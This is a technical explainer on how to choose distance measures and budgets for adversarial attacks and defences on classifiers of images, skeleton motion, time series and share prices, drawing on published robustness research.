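# Choosing the distance between original and altered inputs in adversarial defences for body movement, video, time series and stock prices

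## What the distance does in an attack and in a defence

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered on purpose so that a machine-learning model gives the wrong answer. The alteration is usually so slight that a person comparing the altered input x̃ with the original input x would say that both show the same thing. An adversarial defence is a method for keeping the model's answer right despite such alterations. Attackers and defenders both need a rule for what counts as slight, and they usually use a distance d(x, x̃), a non-negative score of how far x̃ is from x. The score need not be a distance in the strict mathematical sense (it may break the triangle inequality), and attackers and defenders can choose which score to use. Researchers settled on a few simple scores while working on photographs, and these fit recordings of movement, video, medical signals and share prices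 less well.

In the best-known example, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) raised or lowered the pixel values in a photograph of a panda by 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network of that period, then changed its label from "panda" to "gibbon". *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reprints the example.

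A much simpler model shows how this can happen. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Such a model multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the products (plus a constant) and answers "3" or "7" according to the sign of the total. An attacker who may change each pixel by at most ε does the most damage by adding ε wherever that pushes the total the wrong way and subtracting ε everywhere else. These changes all push the total in the same direction, so with n pixels whose weights have average size m, they move it by εmn. The shift therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though no pixel changes by more than ε. On digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, an ε of 0.25 raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. People can see a change that large but still read the digits easily.

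Small perturbations can also fool models that classify data other than images. The review *Deep Learning for Detecting and Locating Myocardial Infarction by Electrocardiogram* describes a result by Han and colleagues, who added small perturbations to a heart recording and caused a very accurate model to classify a normal rhythm as atrial fibrillation with high certainty.

### Norms, the budget and the perturbation set

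Most of the literature measures the difference x̃ − x with an ℓp norm, which computes a size from the entries of the difference one by one:

$$\|\tilde{x}-x\|_p = \Big(\sum_i |\tilde{x}_i - x_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) lists the three distances in common use. ℓ2 is the Euclidean length of the change, ℓ∞ is the largest change to any single entry, and ℓ0, which is not strictly a norm, is the number of entries that changed.

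The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 distances can order two changes differently. Shifting all 784 pixels of a 28 × 28 digit image by 0.25 produces a change with an ℓ∞ size of 0.25 and an ℓ2 size of 7. Turning only one pixel from black to white produces a change of size 1 under both distances. The single-pixel change is therefore the larger of the two under ℓ∞ but much the smaller under ℓ2.

The budget ε is the largest distance at which an altered input still counts as a fair test of the model. The perturbation set of an input x contains every altered input within that distance of x. This set is a ball around x under ℓ2 and a cube around x under ℓ∞. A budget is meaningful only with its distance and units, so papers sometimes translate it into concrete changes to the input. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) do this for photographs whose pixel values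 are rescaled from 0–255 to 0–1. An ℓ2 budget of 1.0 then allows a change, on the original scale, of 255 in one pixel, 25 in each of a hundred pixels, or 8 in each of a thousand.

### Where the distance enters

Many attacks use d as a hard limit. The attacker looks for the x̃ that maximises the model's loss (its training penalty for a wrong answer) while keeping d(x, x̃) at or below ε. The panda attack does this in one step, x̃ = x + ε·sign(∇L), where the gradient ∇L gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest. It uses the sign function because ℓ∞ limits only how far each entry may move, so the best linear step moves every entry by the full ε. Under ℓ2, the step would follow the gradient itself and concentrate most of the change in the few entries that matter most. The choice of d therefore determines the shape of the alteration as well as its size. Projected gradient descent, a stronger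 attack, takes many small steps and returns x̃ to the perturbation set after any step that leaves it.

The attacker can also put d into the objective as a penalty. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) mentions both routes. In the original version, which Carlini and Wagner describe, the attacker minimises

$$c\cdot\|\tilde{x}-x\|_2^2 + \text{loss}(\tilde{x})$$

where the loss is now low when the model outputs the wrong label that the attacker wants. The attacker then repeats the search for different values of c until it yields the closest misleading input it can find. The result is a distance for each input, where a hard limit gives a yes or no at one budget. Here the optimiser puts its changes wherever d charges little for them. If d undercounts flicker, say, the attack will tend to produce flicker.

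Adversarial training turns the attack into part of the defence. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a problem with two layers:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\tilde{x}\,:\,d(x,\tilde{x})\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\tilde{x},y)\Big]$$

The inner maximisation is the attack. For each original x with correct label y, it finds the x̃ in the perturbation set on which the model does worst. The outer minimisation then adjusts the model's parameters θ so that it does better on those inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues showed that searching for the worst case matters. Using a one-step version of the search, they found that training on altered digits cut a network's error on such digits from 89.4% to 17.9%, while training on random noise of the same maximum size left it at 86% or above. Mądry and colleagues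 trained with a stronger attack and kept accuracy above 89% on MNIST (handwritten digits) and at 46% on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) against the strongest attacks they tried.

That formula gives every x̃ in the set the same label as x, y. The training procedure doesn't check whether this label is correct for x̃, but relies on the choice of d and ε to make it so. Mądry and colleagues used ℓ∞ and called more comprehensive notions of perceptual similarity an important direction for future research.

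Randomised smoothing involves no attack at all. The defender adds random noise to many copies of an input, runs the classifier f on each and returns the most common answer:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_{c}\; \mathbb{P}\big(f(x+\eta)=c\big), \qquad \eta\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

If one class wins the vote by a wide margin, no small change to x can overturn it. This makes it possible to give a certificate, which is a proof that no altered input within a stated distance changes the model's output. The distance depends on the noise, so proofs under different distances generally need different noise. Cohen and colleagues showed that independent Gaussian noise protects exactly an ℓ2 ball, meaning that nothing beyond the ball can be guaranteed from f's vote shares alone. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, they certified correct answers for 49% of test images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 and for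 12% at a radius of 3.0.

A defence can also use d without setting a hard limit on the perturbation. *Defending Black-box Skeleton-based Human Activity Classifiers* (Wang, Diao and colleagues, 2022) trains its defence, BEAT, by giving each altered input a weight of exp{g(x̃)[y] − λd(x, x̃)}, where g(x̃)[y] is the classifier's score for the correct label. Each extra unit of distance multiplies the weight by exp(−λ), so distant inputs count for less but are not excluded. A follow-up, *Post-train Black-box Defense via Bayesian Boundary Correction* (Wang and Diao, 2023), connects this to older methods. Using Euclidean distance inside a ball recovers basic adversarial training, and using a Gaussian recovers smoothing, since exp(−λd) is a Gaussian curve when d is squared Euclidean distance. Wang and Diao object that both methods treat all directions alike, whereas real data vary in some directions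 and hardly at all in others.

Last, researchers use d to report results. They give either the share of attacked inputs on which the attack misleads the model at a given d and ε (the attack success rate), or the average distance an attack needed. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) found well over fifty papers that used the same rules. The attacker gets a random test input and can change it within an ℓp budget, and the error rate under attack is the standard and sometimes the only measure.

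Such a figure also depends on what the attacker knows. A white-box attack can read the model's internals, including its gradients, while a black-box attack has no such access but may be able to send the model inputs and collect its outputs. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses the same distinction to classify attacks on deployed models. The designer of an adaptive attack also knows the defence and builds the attack to get round it. Testing only against weak attacks makes a defence look stronger than it is. For example, a defence called defensive distillation had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner then wrote three new attacks, one each for ℓ0, ℓ2 and ℓ∞, that succeeded on 100% of images. The new attacks used the same distances as the earlier ones, so even with a well-chosen d, a low success rate is good evidence for a defence only if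 the attack was strong.

### What a wrong distance does

A perturbation set is too loose when it contains inputs whose meaning has changed. In an attack, this produces false alarms, because the model is counted as failing on inputs that a person would also relabel. In adversarial training, the effect is worse, because the model learns to give the altered inputs their old labels. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) warned in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* that this could amount to poisoning the network.

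In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tested whether alterations within an ℓ∞ budget could change which digit people see in an image. Their automated method found the nearest image of a different digit, after small rotations and shifts, and used it to alter the original. They also altered images by hand. An alteration counted as a success if more than 70% of human labellers agreed on a new digit. At a budget of 0.3, the automated method succeeded on 21% of images and alteration by hand on 26%. At 0.4, the rates were 37% and 88%.

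They then ran these images through a model with a certificate at 0.4. The certificate covered 87% of test images, meaning that the model provably gave the original image's correct label to everything in the perturbation set. The model agreed with people on 60% of the automated alterations and 12% of the handmade ones, the latter about as often as random guessing among ten digits would. The proof was valid, but it guaranteed that the model's label would stay the same even where an alteration had changed the correct one. Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, likewise reports that classifiers trained for norm robustness were more vulnerable to such meaning-changing alterations than undefended ones. The evidence comes mostly from MNIST because, according to Tramèr and colleagues, it was the only image task on which anyone had reached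 budgets large enough for the problem to show.

The opposite mistake is to leave harmless changes out of the set of allowed changes. Then the attack never tries them, the training never covers them, and the reported robustness doesn't measure resistance to them. Sharif and colleagues give the example of slightly rotated or shifted photographs of 32 × 32 pixels, which look nearly the same to people but still mislead classifiers. On a scale where no pixel can change by more than 1, these had an ℓ∞ distance of at least 0.87 from their originals, far beyond any usual budget. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) notes that models hardened against ℓ∞ changes also remain vulnerable to small rotations and translations.

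Changing ε cannot fix both faults when a harmless x̃ lies farther from x than an x̃ whose meaning has changed. An ε small enough to exclude the nearer x̃ leaves the harmless change untested, and an ε large enough to reach the farther one also includes the nearer one, whose original label is now wrong. Only a different d helps. But Tramèr and colleagues proved that a distance which always ranks same-label inputs closer than different-label ones is as hard to construct as a perfect classifier, since anyone who had it could label a new input by its nearest labelled neighbour. In practice, the aim is a d that correctly ranks the changes an attacker is likely to make.

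### Why images got norms, and why sequences are different

The original argument for using ℓ∞ on images was based on the sensor's precision. Goodfellow and colleagues reasoned that an 8-bit file discards differences below 1/255 of the range, so a classifier should not react when every pixel changes by less than that. Researchers also used norms largely for convenience. Norms are easy to implement and to study mathematically, as Goodfellow (2018) points out in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, and once the early papers had used them, later ones needed the same measure to compare results. Carlini and Wagner considered them reasonable approximations to human perception, though none perfect, and wrote that the distance must differ between domains.

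An ℓp norm ignores the order of a sequence, because shuffling the entries of x and x̃ in the same way leaves the distance between them unchanged. Suppose a wrist is 1 cm out of place in every frame of a recording. If the error always points the same way, the arm has shifted by 1 cm. If the error reverses direction every frame at 30 frames a second, it adds an acceleration of 36 metres per second squared to the wrist, more than three times gravity. The two errors have identical ℓ2 and ℓ∞ sizes. The ℓ2 distance can also be larger for a short delay than for a long ripple. Delaying a single spike of height 1 by one sample gives a distance of about 1.4 from the original, while adding a ripple of height 0.05 along 400 samples gives only 1.0.

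Bodies also have bones of fixed length, so an altered movement that stretches a forearm is suspect even if its measured distance from the original is small. Units cause another problem that is easy to miss. A stock model may take in prices in dollars and volumes in shares, and if the distance is a plain sum of squares, it will depend mostly on whichever column has the bigger numbers.

The choice of distance also depends on who has to be fooled. An altered photograph has to fool anyone who looks at it, and an altered heart recording has to fool a cardiologist. Altered prices may not have to fool anybody in particular, only a market in which other traders respond to what the attacker does. The observer may even be on the attacker's side. Gilmer and colleagues describe pirates who stream a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter to viewers who will put up with heavy cropping as long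 as they can follow the fight. A distance based on what the eye can detect would rule out this attack, even though people carry it out in practice.

Wang and colleagues listed the need for prior knowledge about the distance d as one limitation of their defence for body movement. They hoped to extend the defence to videos and stock prices, each with its own d. Wang and Diao's follow-up added photographs.

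## Deciding which changes count as small, and how small

The choice of a distance begins with the data and the attacker, and the formula comes later. A defender can take four steps in order:

1. List the changes that leave the correct label intact. A person who drinks water while kneeling is still drinking water.
2. List the changes that alter the label, and look hardest for small ones. In a photograph of a bird, covering the bird is enough, however little of the picture it fills.
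3. State what the attacker can change, physically or financially: which entries, at which moments and at what price.
4. Name who would notice, whether a person or a program, and whether that observer has the original to compare.

The weakness in the drinking example occurs in real models. In *Bones of Contention*, Cao, Ye and colleagues (2025) attacked models that recognise actions from a person's recorded joint positions. When they changed only the posture of the lower body, the models tended to change their label for what the arms were doing.

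The third step distinguishes between the two attackers that Cao and colleagues considered. One intercepts the recording on its way to a server and can move any joint in any frame, as long as the result still looks like the original action. The other is the person being filmed, who can change their posture as much as they like, but only to postures a body can hold. A cap on the total movement of the joints is suitable for the first attacker, but it rules out nearly everything the second would try.

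Two changes of the same ℓ2 size can differ greatly in how noticeable they are. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, a change with an ℓ2 size of 19. When they added random noise of the same ℓ2 size to the original photograph, the noise was imperceptible.

The defender can use the lists to check a candidate distance quickly by computing d for a few harmless changes and a few harmful ones; the harmless ones should score lower. Goodfellow made this comparison with handwritten digits and found that under ℓ0, ℓ1 (the sum of the absolute changes) and ℓ2, some pairs of different digits are closer together than a digit and a noisy copy of itself. ℓ∞ does better on noise but fails on slightly rotated photographs.

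No formula will match the lists exactly. Franco, Kempkes and colleagues (2024), in *Quadratic Advantage with Quantum Randomized Smoothing Applied to Time-Series Analysis*, define the ideal certificate as one that covers every x̃ with the same meaning as x, and treat an ℓp limit as a workable substitute. They also describe an admittedly contrived case in which a standard measure of overlap between two quantum states drops to its minimum of zero while the classifier's confidence in the right label stays the same.

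### The two opposite errors

Tramèr and colleagues gave names to the two errors that a badly fitted distance encourages. Write f(x) for the model's label and O(x) for the label that people would give. Both errors concern an altered input x̃ within the budget of an original x that the model classifies correctly:

- A sensitivity error occurs when f(x̃) ≠ f(x) although O(x̃) = O(x). The model reacts to a change that means nothing.
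- An invariance error occurs when f(x̃) = f(x) although O(x̃) ≠ O(x). The model ignores a change that alters the true label.

Sharif and colleagues recruited 399 people online to test the usual assumption that O stays the same everywhere within the budget. One group labelled original images, and a second labelled images altered to fool a neural network. A third group saw images altered by about the same distance, but to fool people as well. A team member made the third set of digits by hand in a photo editor. For the colour photographs, the researchers ran nearly the same attack twice, once to raise the score on SSIM, a measure of how similar two images look, and once to lower it.

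| Distance and images | Originals | Altered to fool the network | Altered to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0, just under 5% of pixels (MNIST) | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| ℓ2 of 6 (CIFAR-10) | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| ℓ∞ of 0.1 (CIFAR-10) | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The percentages are the share of labels that people got right. Sharif and colleagues concluded that a small ℓp distance is neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike. They added that this doesn't make published adversarial examples invalid, because ordinary attacks do not try to mislead people. The limit permits images that would mislead people, but something else usually keeps attacks from producing them. They suggested setting a separate threshold for each input, though they had no automatic way to do it.

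Tramèr and colleagues then looked at how defended models classify images whose meaning has changed. Altering about 26 of a digit's 784 pixels led people to agree on a new label for 55 of 100 digits. An undefended network gave those digits the new label 80% of the time, while the three networks that best withstood attacks on a few pixels did so only 27% to 47% of the time. Adding small rotations and shifts to the training images helped a little, but models trained against large ℓ∞ changes still did worse than the undefended one.

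Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, found the same fault in colour photographs at the usual CIFAR-10 budget, an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. Their best model misclassified 2,629 of 10,000 attacked test images. Three members of the team and GPT-4 then labelled those images. An image counted as valid if two of the four labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. By that rule, 727 images no longer fitted their original label, and excluding them raised the model's accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%. Three raters from the same team are very few, and the images came from attacks on an unusually robust network, which fool people more often. Still, if the figure is even roughly right, some of the errors counted against models on this benchmark are due to a fault in the perturbation set.

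Another response is to train on the relabelled images. *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) tried this on MNIST and reports that human labels worked better than labels assigned by an algorithm. So a defender can fix some invariance errors without changing the distance, but needs people to label the altered inputs.

### Mathematical properties that matter in use

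A distance that ranks changes correctly can still be awkward to use. The table below compares the two most common norms with dynamic time warping (DTW), a distance that allows for stretches and shifts in time when comparing two series.

| Property | What it is for | ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | DTW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle inequality, d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z) | Setting ε from the gap between classes; some proofs | Holds | Fails |
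| Differentiability | Attacks that follow the gradient of d | Almost everywhere | No, so attackers approximate it |
| Easy projection | Returning x̃ to the perturbation set after each step | Short formula | No short formula |
| Running time for a series of length T | Every attack step that computes d | Proportional to T | Proportional to T² |
| Independence from units | Combining prices with volumes, or metres with degrees | No | No |

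When a distance lacks a property that a method needs, there is often a workaround. Belkhouja, Yan and Doppa (2022), in *Dynamic Time Warping based Adversarial Framework for Time-Series Domain*, found exact DTW too slow to recompute at every step of an attack. Their attack instead picks one random alignment of the two series at the start and measures the distance along it. DTW is the minimum over all alignments, so this distance is never smaller than the DTW distance, and any altered series x̃ that meets the limit along the chosen alignment also meets the DTW limit.

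Projection can be difficult even for a simple norm. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) avoided projection in their ℓ1 attack by using the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, which solves a linear problem at each step and so never leaves the set of allowed changes.

When columns use different units, the usual remedy is to divide each one by its typical spread before computing the distance d. The defender should also measure the distance to the altered input x̃ that the attacker can actually deliver. *RoBIC* (2021), a benchmark for image classifiers, points out that most attacks produce continuous numbers and neglect the rounding that occurs when the image is saved.

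### Four ways to set the budget

A sensible ε is large enough to include harmless variation and small enough to exclude changes of meaning. To estimate the lower limit, the defender can record the same thing several times, compute d between the repeats and take a high percentile, such as the 95th. This extends the older argument from sensor precision, which *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) called "reasonable but arbitrary". Repeats capture the instrument's rounding along with other harmless variation, such as a sensor strapped on at a slightly different angle.

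The gap between classes sets an upper limit on ε, the largest change allowed. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues measured how far each training image lay from the nearest one with a different label in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020). Under ℓ∞, the smallest such distance was 0.737 on MNIST and 0.212 on CIFAR-10. If ε is at most half that distance, no altered input can be less than ε away from training images of two different classes. This limits ε to about 0.37 on MNIST and 0.106 on CIFAR-10.

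Siedel, Vock and colleagues (2022), in *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness*, built a test on this rule. The test adds random noise up to half the gap between classes and measures the relative loss of accuracy, which a good enough classifier could in theory avoid. The half-gap was a poor guide to how much noise to use in training. Their CIFAR-10 models had the best accuracy on clean images with training noise of about 0.01, a tenth of the half-gap, and training at the half-gap cut that accuracy from 91.7% to 86.1%.

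The half-gap is also too large a limit to ensure that changes preserve an image's meaning. On CIFAR-10 it is 0.106, yet people in the study by Sharif and colleagues labelled only 36% of images correctly at 0.1. On MNIST it is 0.37, well above the 0.3 at which Tramèr and colleagues could already change the digit that people saw. The measured gap covers only the images in the dataset, while an attacker can make new ones that lie between them. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that such close images may exist but argue that they are too rare to appear in the test sets. This is a fair defence of their claim about accuracy on those sets, but an attacker can use inputs from outside them.

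In other datasets, the smallest gap between classes is too small to be useful. *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation* (2021) examined thirteen datasets and found that five contained examples with very similar features but different labels. In the worst case, separating the classes by even a tiny distance meant removing 32% of the examples. Sometimes the cause is a mistake in the data. When Yang and colleagues removed three of the 73,257 images in a set of house numbers, including a duplicate with conflicting labels, the smallest gap rose to 0.094. The defender should therefore look at the closest pairs before using their distance.

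When the attacker has to avoid notice, the defender can measure which changes people notice. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, showed 330 people photographs of birds and asked whether each one had been altered. People mostly missed changes with an ℓ∞ size of 1/255. A majority noticed at 4/255, and more than 80% of answers were right at 8/255, the budget that many papers use. A detection threshold is usually stricter than a limit based on whether the meaning changes, since people can notice an alteration and still recognise the bird.

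The result also depends on what the observers see. *Understanding the Vulnerability of Skeleton-based Human Activity Recognition via Black-box Attack* (2022) describes a stricter test for body movement. Viewers watched the original and altered motions side by side, knew which was the original, and answered whether the two looked the same. The researchers excluded anyone who scored below 80% on a separate check for random answers. On average, viewers said that 89.9% of the altered motions looked the same as the originals.

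Such tests need clean original recordings. *Understanding the Robustness of Skeleton-based Action Recognition under Adversarial Attack* (2021) left one large dataset out of its viewer studies because the originals already jittered. Noisy data can also make automatic scores less reliable. *Quality-Preserving Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Skeleton-based Human Action Recognition* (2026) reports that noise kept two common measures of realism from detecting the alterations made by other attacks.

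When nobody is watching the inputs, the attacker's resources may be the only limit on the size of a change. ε can then be a sum of money or a number of sensors to tamper with, and a natural upper limit is the point where the attack costs more than it could earn. For share prices, that cost includes the orders an attacker has to place to move the market.

### A worked example of the half-gap rule

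Suppose a defender has recordings of two hand gestures (the numbers here are invented). Repeat recordings of the same gesture lie within 1.2 of each other in 95% of cases, and the nearest pair from different gestures is 2.0 apart. An ε of 1.0, half that gap, excludes some harmless variation. An ε of 1.2 includes nearly all of it, but the perturbation sets of the nearest pair overlap, and an x̃ that lies 1.0 from both recordings would need both labels. No ε includes nearly all the harmless variation without causing this overlap, so the distance is unsuitable for these data.

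The next step is to find out why the repeats differ. If they differ mostly in timing, a distance that discounts timing might put 95% of them within 0.5 and the nearest different pair 1.8 apart (these figures are also invented). Any ε from 0.5 to 0.9 would then work. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) likewise notes that in real image datasets a sample can lie closer to another class than to the rest of its own. The paper therefore measures both the spread within classes and the gap between them.

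The half-gap rule relies on the triangle inequality. Let the classes be at least 2r apart, and suppose some x̃ lies less than r from an input x₁ in one class and less than r from an input x₂ in the other. Then

$$d(x_1,x_2)\;\le\; d(x_1,\tilde{x})+d(\tilde{x},x_2)\;<\;2r,$$

which contradicts the gap. Yang and colleagues use the same inequality to prove that a robust classifier exists. Their classifier picks the class whose nearest member is closest. Moving an input by r changes its distance to any class by at most r, so its own class ends up at most r away and every other class at least r away.

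Under DTW the argument breaks down, as three short invented series show:

- A = (0, 0, 0, 0, 0), with no pulse
- B = (0, 0, 1, 0, 0), with a short pulse
- C = (0, 1, 1, 1, 0), with a long pulse

If DTW adds up the absolute differences between matched entries, A and C are 3 apart, which suggests a safe ε of 1.5. But B is only 1 from A and 0 from C, because DTW can match the single 1 in B to all three 1s in C. B is therefore in both perturbation sets. A defender who uses DTW can still measure the gap between classes, but also has to search directly for inputs that are close to both.

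### Comparing results under two distances

On a 784-pixel digit, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 allows changes with an ℓ2 size of up to 8.4, which is 28 times an ℓ2 budget of 0.3. An attack that succeeds 60% of the time under the ℓ2 budget is therefore not necessarily weaker than one that succeeds 90% of the time under the ℓ∞ budget. At equal radius, the ℓ∞ set contains all the other ℓp sets, so Cao and colleagues search it for stronger attacks.

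Belkhouja and colleagues prove a similar result for DTW. At the same numerical limit, DTW allows a set of inputs that strictly contains the set allowed by squared Euclidean distance, because point-by-point comparison is one of the alignments available to DTW. They present this as a reason to prefer DTW, since it exposes failures that a Euclidean attack would miss. The theorem on its own is weak support, because a larger set gives the attacker more options whether or not the extra inputs keep their meaning. Their better evidence is that under ℓ2, some of the altered series lay farther from their originals than series from different classes lay from each other.

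*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) notes that accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on true robust accuracy. A weak optimiser for one distance can therefore make a defence look more robust under that distance than it is.

To compare fairly, researchers measure changes against a common reference point instead of using the same numerical limit everywhere. The simplest adjustment is for input length. *RoBIC* divides the ℓ2 size of a change by √n, so that changing all n entries by ε gives a score of ε. It also reports the distortion that halves a model's accuracy. Similarly, *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019) sets its ℓ∞ budgets so that the best attack leaves about 50% accuracy, because attacks are hard to tell apart when nearly all of them succeed or nearly all fail.

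Kang and colleagues worked out a fuller method for attacks as different as ℓ∞ noise, elastic warping and artificial fog. For each attack A they train models against it and record the best accuracy, ATA, that such training achieves at each size. The range of sizes starts where this accuracy is still close to that on unaltered images, and ends where it falls below 25% or the images confuse people. From that range they pick six sizes at which ATA follows the values for ℓ∞ as closely as possible. A model M then gets the score

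$$\text{UAR}(A)=100\times\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\text{accuracy of } M \text{ under } A \text{ at } \varepsilon_k}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\text{ATA}(A,\varepsilon_k)}.$$

A score of 100 means the model does as well overall as models trained against that attack. The range of sizes tested can change the conclusion. For example, a model trained against ℓ2 changes seemed to resist elastic warping at small sizes but failed at large ones.

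Matching budgets on accuracy is a good way to compare defences but a poor way to choose between distances, because it makes the attacks about equally hard by design. To choose a distance, the defender should match the budgets on something outside the model, such as the percentile of repeat recordings they cover, the share of observers who notice the change or the cost to the attacker. In the invented gesture example, that means testing the first distance at 1.2 and the second at 0.5, since each budget covers 95% of the repeats.

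## Movement of bodies and vehicles: positions, speeds and bone lengths

Motion-capture systems and depth cameras record a moving person as a skeleton, a list of joints with three coordinates each for every frame. Action-recognition models identify the action in the recording, such as drinking or throwing. The NTU60 dataset contains 56,568 recordings of 40 people performing 60 actions, with 25 joints per skeleton. A recording sampled at 60 frames contains 60 × 25 × 3 = 4,500 numbers, somewhat more than a colour photograph of 32 × 32 pixels.

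Joint positions and speeds can vary far less freely than pixels, because bones tie the joints together and muscles can accelerate them only so fast. *Emotion Loss Attacking* (Liu, Xu and Zheng, 2024) notes that a skeleton usually has fewer than 100 degrees of freedom. Altering a single joint or frame produces jitter or a bone of the wrong length, and both are obvious to anyone watching. An ℓ2 distance on joint positions has no term for jitter or bone length.

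### What position error misses

The wrist in the earlier example could instead be off along one axis either by a constant 2 cm or by +2 cm and −2 cm in alternate frames.

| Size of the error, in cm | Constant +2 | Alternating +2, −2 |
|---|---|---|
| Position | 2 | 2 |
| First difference (velocity, per frame) | 0 | 4 |
| Second difference (acceleration, per frame squared) | 0 | 8 |

A viewer would see an arm held slightly out of place in the first and a violently shaking hand in the second.

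Wrist movements with the same position error can also change bone length by different amounts. If a forearm is 25 cm long and the wrist moves 2 cm straight away from the elbow, the forearm grows to 27 cm. If the wrist moves 2 cm at a right angle to the forearm, the length becomes √(25² + 2²), or about 25.1 cm, and the movement looks like a small turn of the elbow.

### Attacks that limit acceleration and bone length

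People easily recognise unnatural motion, so attackers added terms to their losses that penalise it. The white-box attack in *SMART* (2019) tries to fool the classifier while keeping a perceptual loss small. This loss combines the ℓ2 error in joint positions with the errors in acceleration and bone length. The researchers compared the full loss with ℓ2 alone, ℓ2 plus acceleration, and ℓ2 plus bone length. Viewers shown randomly chosen motions from these versions found those made with the full loss the most natural. The later version of the paper, *Understanding the Robustness of Skeleton-based Action Recognition under Adversarial Attack*, explains that such studies are needed because an attack can always reach a high success rate if it is allowed to make visible changes.

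Liu and colleagues made a similar comparison between Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2 attack and an attack that uses their own distance. Their distance adds up the relative changes in bone length, in the angle between connected bones and in joint speed, plus the change in features that an emotion-recognition network extracts from the motion. Both attacks succeeded every time against HCN, an older action-recognition network. The ℓ2 attack changed bone lengths by 4.67% on average and angles by 24.1%, while the attack using the new distance changed them by 1.3% and 6.7%.

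Some of that gap must come from the optimiser, since the new attack also finished with a smaller ℓ2 change (0.21 against 0.28), even though the older attack was minimising ℓ2. The emotion features added little. Without them, the angle change was 7.1% and the bone-length change was 1.2%. The speed term divides by the joint's original speed, so it fails when a joint is stationary. It also ignores the direction of travel.

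CIASA, another white-box attack, keeps the ℓ∞ norm but gives each joint its own limit. Wang and colleagues used limits of 0.01 for the hips, 0.05 for the knees, 0.15 for the ankles and 0.25 for the feet. Separate limits suit a body better than a single limit because feet travel much farther than hips in most actions. CIASA also uses a second network, trained to tell real skeletons from altered ones, to keep the poses plausible.

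*Adversarial Bone Length Attack on Action Recognition* (Tanaka, Kera and Kawamoto, 2021) took nearly the opposite approach and changed only the lengths of the bones. The attack could alter only about 30 numbers, yet it fooled models more than 90% of the time in some settings. This result complicates the idea that a bone-length error always marks a bad alteration. A recording in which the forearm is 2% longer throughout could show a different person making the same movement, but no real forearm grows and shrinks from frame to frame. A distance that compares each bone with the original in every frame gives the same value for a steady 2% error as for one that flips between +2% and −2%.

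### The distance in BEAT

Wang and colleagues moved these ideas from attack to defence. The distance in BEAT, their defence for action recognition, is

$$d(x,\tilde{x})=\frac{1}{MB}\sum_{m,b}\big(\ell_{m,b}-\tilde{\ell}_{m,b}\big)^2+\frac{1}{MJ}\sum_{k=0}^{2}\sum_{m,j}\big\|q^{k}_{m,j}-\tilde{q}^{k}_{m,j}\big\|_2^2$$

for a recording with M frames, B bones and J joints. The first sum compares the length ℓ of every bone in every frame. The second compares the position of every joint (k = 0), its velocity (k = 1) and its acceleration (k = 2). Wang and colleagues stopped at acceleration to save computation.

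In the wrist example, the constant offset adds 2² = 4 per frame to the second sum, while the alternating offset adds 2² + 4² + 8² = 84, or 21 times as much. This factor depends on the unit of time, because position, velocity and acceleration have no separate weights in the formula. If time were measured in seconds instead of frames, at 30 frames a second, the squared velocity error would grow by a factor of 900 and the squared acceleration error by 810,000, and position would hardly count. Anyone who reuses the formula therefore has to choose the balance between the three deliberately.

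The distance also compares the two recordings frame by frame, so a delay increases it. If someone starts the same throw three frames later, the action is still a throw, but every fast-moving joint has a large error in position, velocity and acceleration.

### From the distance to a trained defence

BEAT's weights for altered recordings define a probability distribution around the original, with

$$p(\tilde{x}\mid x,y)\;\propto\;\exp\{g(\tilde{x})[y]-\lambda\, d(x,\tilde{x})\}$$

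where g(x̃)[y] is again the correct label's score. Researchers call this an energy-based model: the energy is the exponent with its sign reversed, and inputs with low energy are probable. Training then repeats three steps:

1. Start from the original recording plus a random perturbation.
2. Move x̃ ten times by a small step up the slope of the exponent, adding a little random noise each time. This procedure, Langevin sampling, ends up more often in probable places than in improbable ones.
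3. Adjust the parameters so that the correct label gets a higher score on x̃. The same update also includes the ordinary classification loss on the original recordings and a term that makes real recordings more probable than recordings the model has generated.

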